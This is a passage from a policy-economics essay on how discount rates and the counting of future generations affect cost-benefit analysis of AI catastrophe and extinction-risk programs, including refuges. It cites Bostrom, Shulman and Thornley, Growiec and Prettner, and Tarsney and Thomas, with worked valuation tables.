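|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life after AI is as good as now | 9.4 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 13.5 |
| Life after AI is twice as good | 9.2 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 4.9 |

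*Best number of years to wait before launching.*

A higher discount rate lengthens the wait in the first row and shortens it in the second. If AI only adds years to the end of people's lives, its benefits are far away and impatient people care less about them. If it also makes life much better, the benefits start immediately and impatient people want them sooner. With these inputs, a higher rate starts to shorten the wait once life after AI is about 23 percent better than life now. Nobody can estimate how much better life would be, so even an analyst who was sure of the discount rate wouldn't know whether a higher one favored delay.

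In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. He suggests moving quickly until the technology exists and then perhaps pausing briefly before using it fully, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. He also warns that a short pause could become a permanent ban.

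*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about when to pause. In its main model, a one-month pause at the start of a rapid takeoff in AI abilities raises the chance of survival by about 12 percent in relative terms. If developers also move their research computing into safety work, the increase is about 29 percent. The value of a pause falls over time and turns negative after about 16 months, because by then the existing models are dangerous to keep running. The result can change if stronger models make safety research more productive, as Bostrom assumes. Discounting can't settle this disagreement, since even a 7 percent rate changes values by only about 9 percent over 16 months.

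The discount rate matters far more if AI's gains come first and the catastrophe comes generations later. Growiec and Prettner consider a planner who can choose 30 percent growth followed by certain human extinction at a known date. With their preferred curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 5 percent, the planner accepts if extinction is at least 118 years away. That minimum rises to 196 years at 3 percent, 613 years at 1 percent and 3,567 years at 0.2 percent. These rates, unlike OMB's, apply to wellbeing.

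### Benefits to people who are not yet alive

The value of a statistical life (VSL) covers only people who would be exposed to the risk, because it reflects what people pay to make their own deaths less likely. If a catastrophe in 2035 prevented the existence of someone who would have lived in 2150, that person would never have been exposed to the risk, so the VSL includes no value for whether that person exists.

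Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were alive in 2025. The other 20 percent would go mainly to children born in between, who would be exposed too. Counting only the 80 percent reduces the benefit in the standard case to $834 billion at 2 percent, $756 billion at 3 percent and $517 billion at 7 percent. The $400 billion package still passes at every rate. (Since the VSL counts every death equally, a share based on deaths would suit it better. That share would be closer to 90 percent, because young children are a small part of the population but have the most years left.)

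Counting only people alive now makes a bigger difference for later dangers, because those people would make up a smaller share of the victims. Even if that share stayed at 80 percent, the package would break even at a 7 percent discount rate only if the benefit arrived within about 14 years, compared with 17 years when everyone counts.

Including later generations makes the discount rate much more important. A benefit of $1 a year that starts after year 10 and never ends has a present value of:

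1 / [r × (1 + r)^10]

A benefit of $1 a year that starts in ten years and continues forever is worth $41 today at a discount rate of 2 percent, $25 at 3 percent and $7 at 7 percent. Under the declining schedule that OMB issued in 2023, it is worth about $47, counting from 2026 and holding the last published rate of 1.1 percent forever. About $8 of that comes from the years after 2172, when the schedule ends. If the rate instead fell to 0.5 percent after 2172, the total would be $57, so a guess about interest rates in the late 22nd century can change the result by a fifth.

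Suppose a program cuts the risk of human extinction in year 10 by 0.1 percentage points, and an agency values every later year of American life at $100,000. With a constant population of 330 million, the expected benefit is $33 billion a year. The table also lists separately the benefit to people born after year 10, roughly assuming that their share of the population rises steadily from zero to 100 percent over the next 90 years.

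| | 2 percent | 2023 schedule | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of all life-years after year 10 | $1.35 trillion | $1.57 trillion | $818 billion | $240 billion |
| Part that goes to people born after year 10 | $640 billion | $850 billion | $290 billion | $41 billion |

The benefit to people born after year 10 is worth about 16 times as much at a 2 percent discount rate as at 7 percent, while the ratio for preventing deaths in year 10 is 1.6. The declining schedule adds about a third to the value for later generations but makes no difference to the standard case.

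The choice of rate can therefore decide whether the government should build refuges, meaning shelters from which a small group could rebuild civilization after a catastrophe. Refuges would save few of the people alive today, so nearly all of their value lies in later generations. If a $100 billion refuge program secured the benefits in the second row, it would pass easily at 2 and 3 percent and fail at 7 percent. (A small group of survivors would take a long time to grow back to 330 million, so the true values would be lower.)

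### Should an agency count them?

Shulman and Thornley want governments to count future generations only as far as present people care about them. They would add to cost-benefit analysis citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, which is what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would each pay $5 a year for refuges and similar projects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. There is some precedent for this. When the Justice Department analyzed a rule on access for wheelchair users, it considered what other people would pay to make buildings accessible.

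Under this approach the discount rate hardly matters, because the approach measures what people alive today would pay now. Ten years of such payments are worth $14.8 billion at 2 percent and $11.6 billion at 7 percent. Finding out what people would pay is the harder problem, because an agency could get very different values depending on how it worded the question. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. That share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

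Counting only people now alive is close to what governments already do. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* observes that voters and governments usually give little weight to people not yet conceived, and not much more to living people in other countries. This describes current practice but doesn't justify it. Bostrom's model also counts only people now alive, but a reply in the same online discussion presents this as one part of a more complex moral view.

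Many longtermists would give future people's wellbeing the same weight as ours, which means setting pure time preference at or near zero. If the value of a year of life also rises as fast as income, growth can cancel the rest of the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner point out that, with no discounting left, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value. Analysts can then no longer use cost-benefit analysis to compare programs.

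One way to keep the total finite is to allow for the chance that something else ends humanity first. If that chance stayed at 17 percent a century, which is the total risk in Shulman and Thornley's estimate for global catastrophes, $1 a year starting after year 10 would be worth more than $500, and the example's $33 billion a year would be worth about $17 trillion. On this view, even the 2 percent rate leaves out most of the value of preventing extinction.

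Shulman and Thornley warn that a government with these priorities might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, build sealed colonies underground, and cut Social Security to fund them. They also argue that following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce extinction risk by almost as much, since the most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test. This argument depends on the discount rate more than they acknowledge. It is convincing for cheap measures against dangers in the next decade, but at a 7 percent rate many measures against later dangers would fail the test.

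Other people doubt that failing to bring someone into existence is a loss, because no one exists to be worse off and no one would have paid to prevent it. On this view, a price of $100,000 for each missing year of life is meaningless, whether the discount rate is 2 or 7 percent.

A weaker form of this doubt is whether the value of the future grows with the number of people in it. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, compare several views. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, so each additional happy life makes the world better. On a critical-level view, a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. The average view judges a world by its average wellbeing. Suppose 10 billion people each have a wellbeing of 1. On the average view, raising them all to 2 is better than adding any number of new people at 1.5, but on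 the total view, adding enough new people at 1.5 is better.

Tarsney and Thomas show that the average view may, in practice, give much more weight to extinction than it seems to. The average includes everyone our choices can't affect, such as people who have already died and perhaps the enormous number of animals that have lived. When that group is very large, each new life at a given level above its average raises the overall average by almost the same tiny amount, so a million such lives count for about a million times as much as one. The average view then behaves like a critical-level view, with the threshold at the average wellbeing of the unaffected group. If future people would live better than that, preventing extinction could matter a great deal even to someone who rejects the total view.

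None of these views gives an agency a dollar value for a future person, but the agency can calculate how high that value would have to be to change its decision. At a 2 percent discount rate, the costs of the permanent $30 billion rule exceed its benefits by $458 billion. A benefit to later generations of about $11 billion a year, or $34 per American, would make up the difference if it started after year 10. At 3 percent, about $7 per American a year would be enough.
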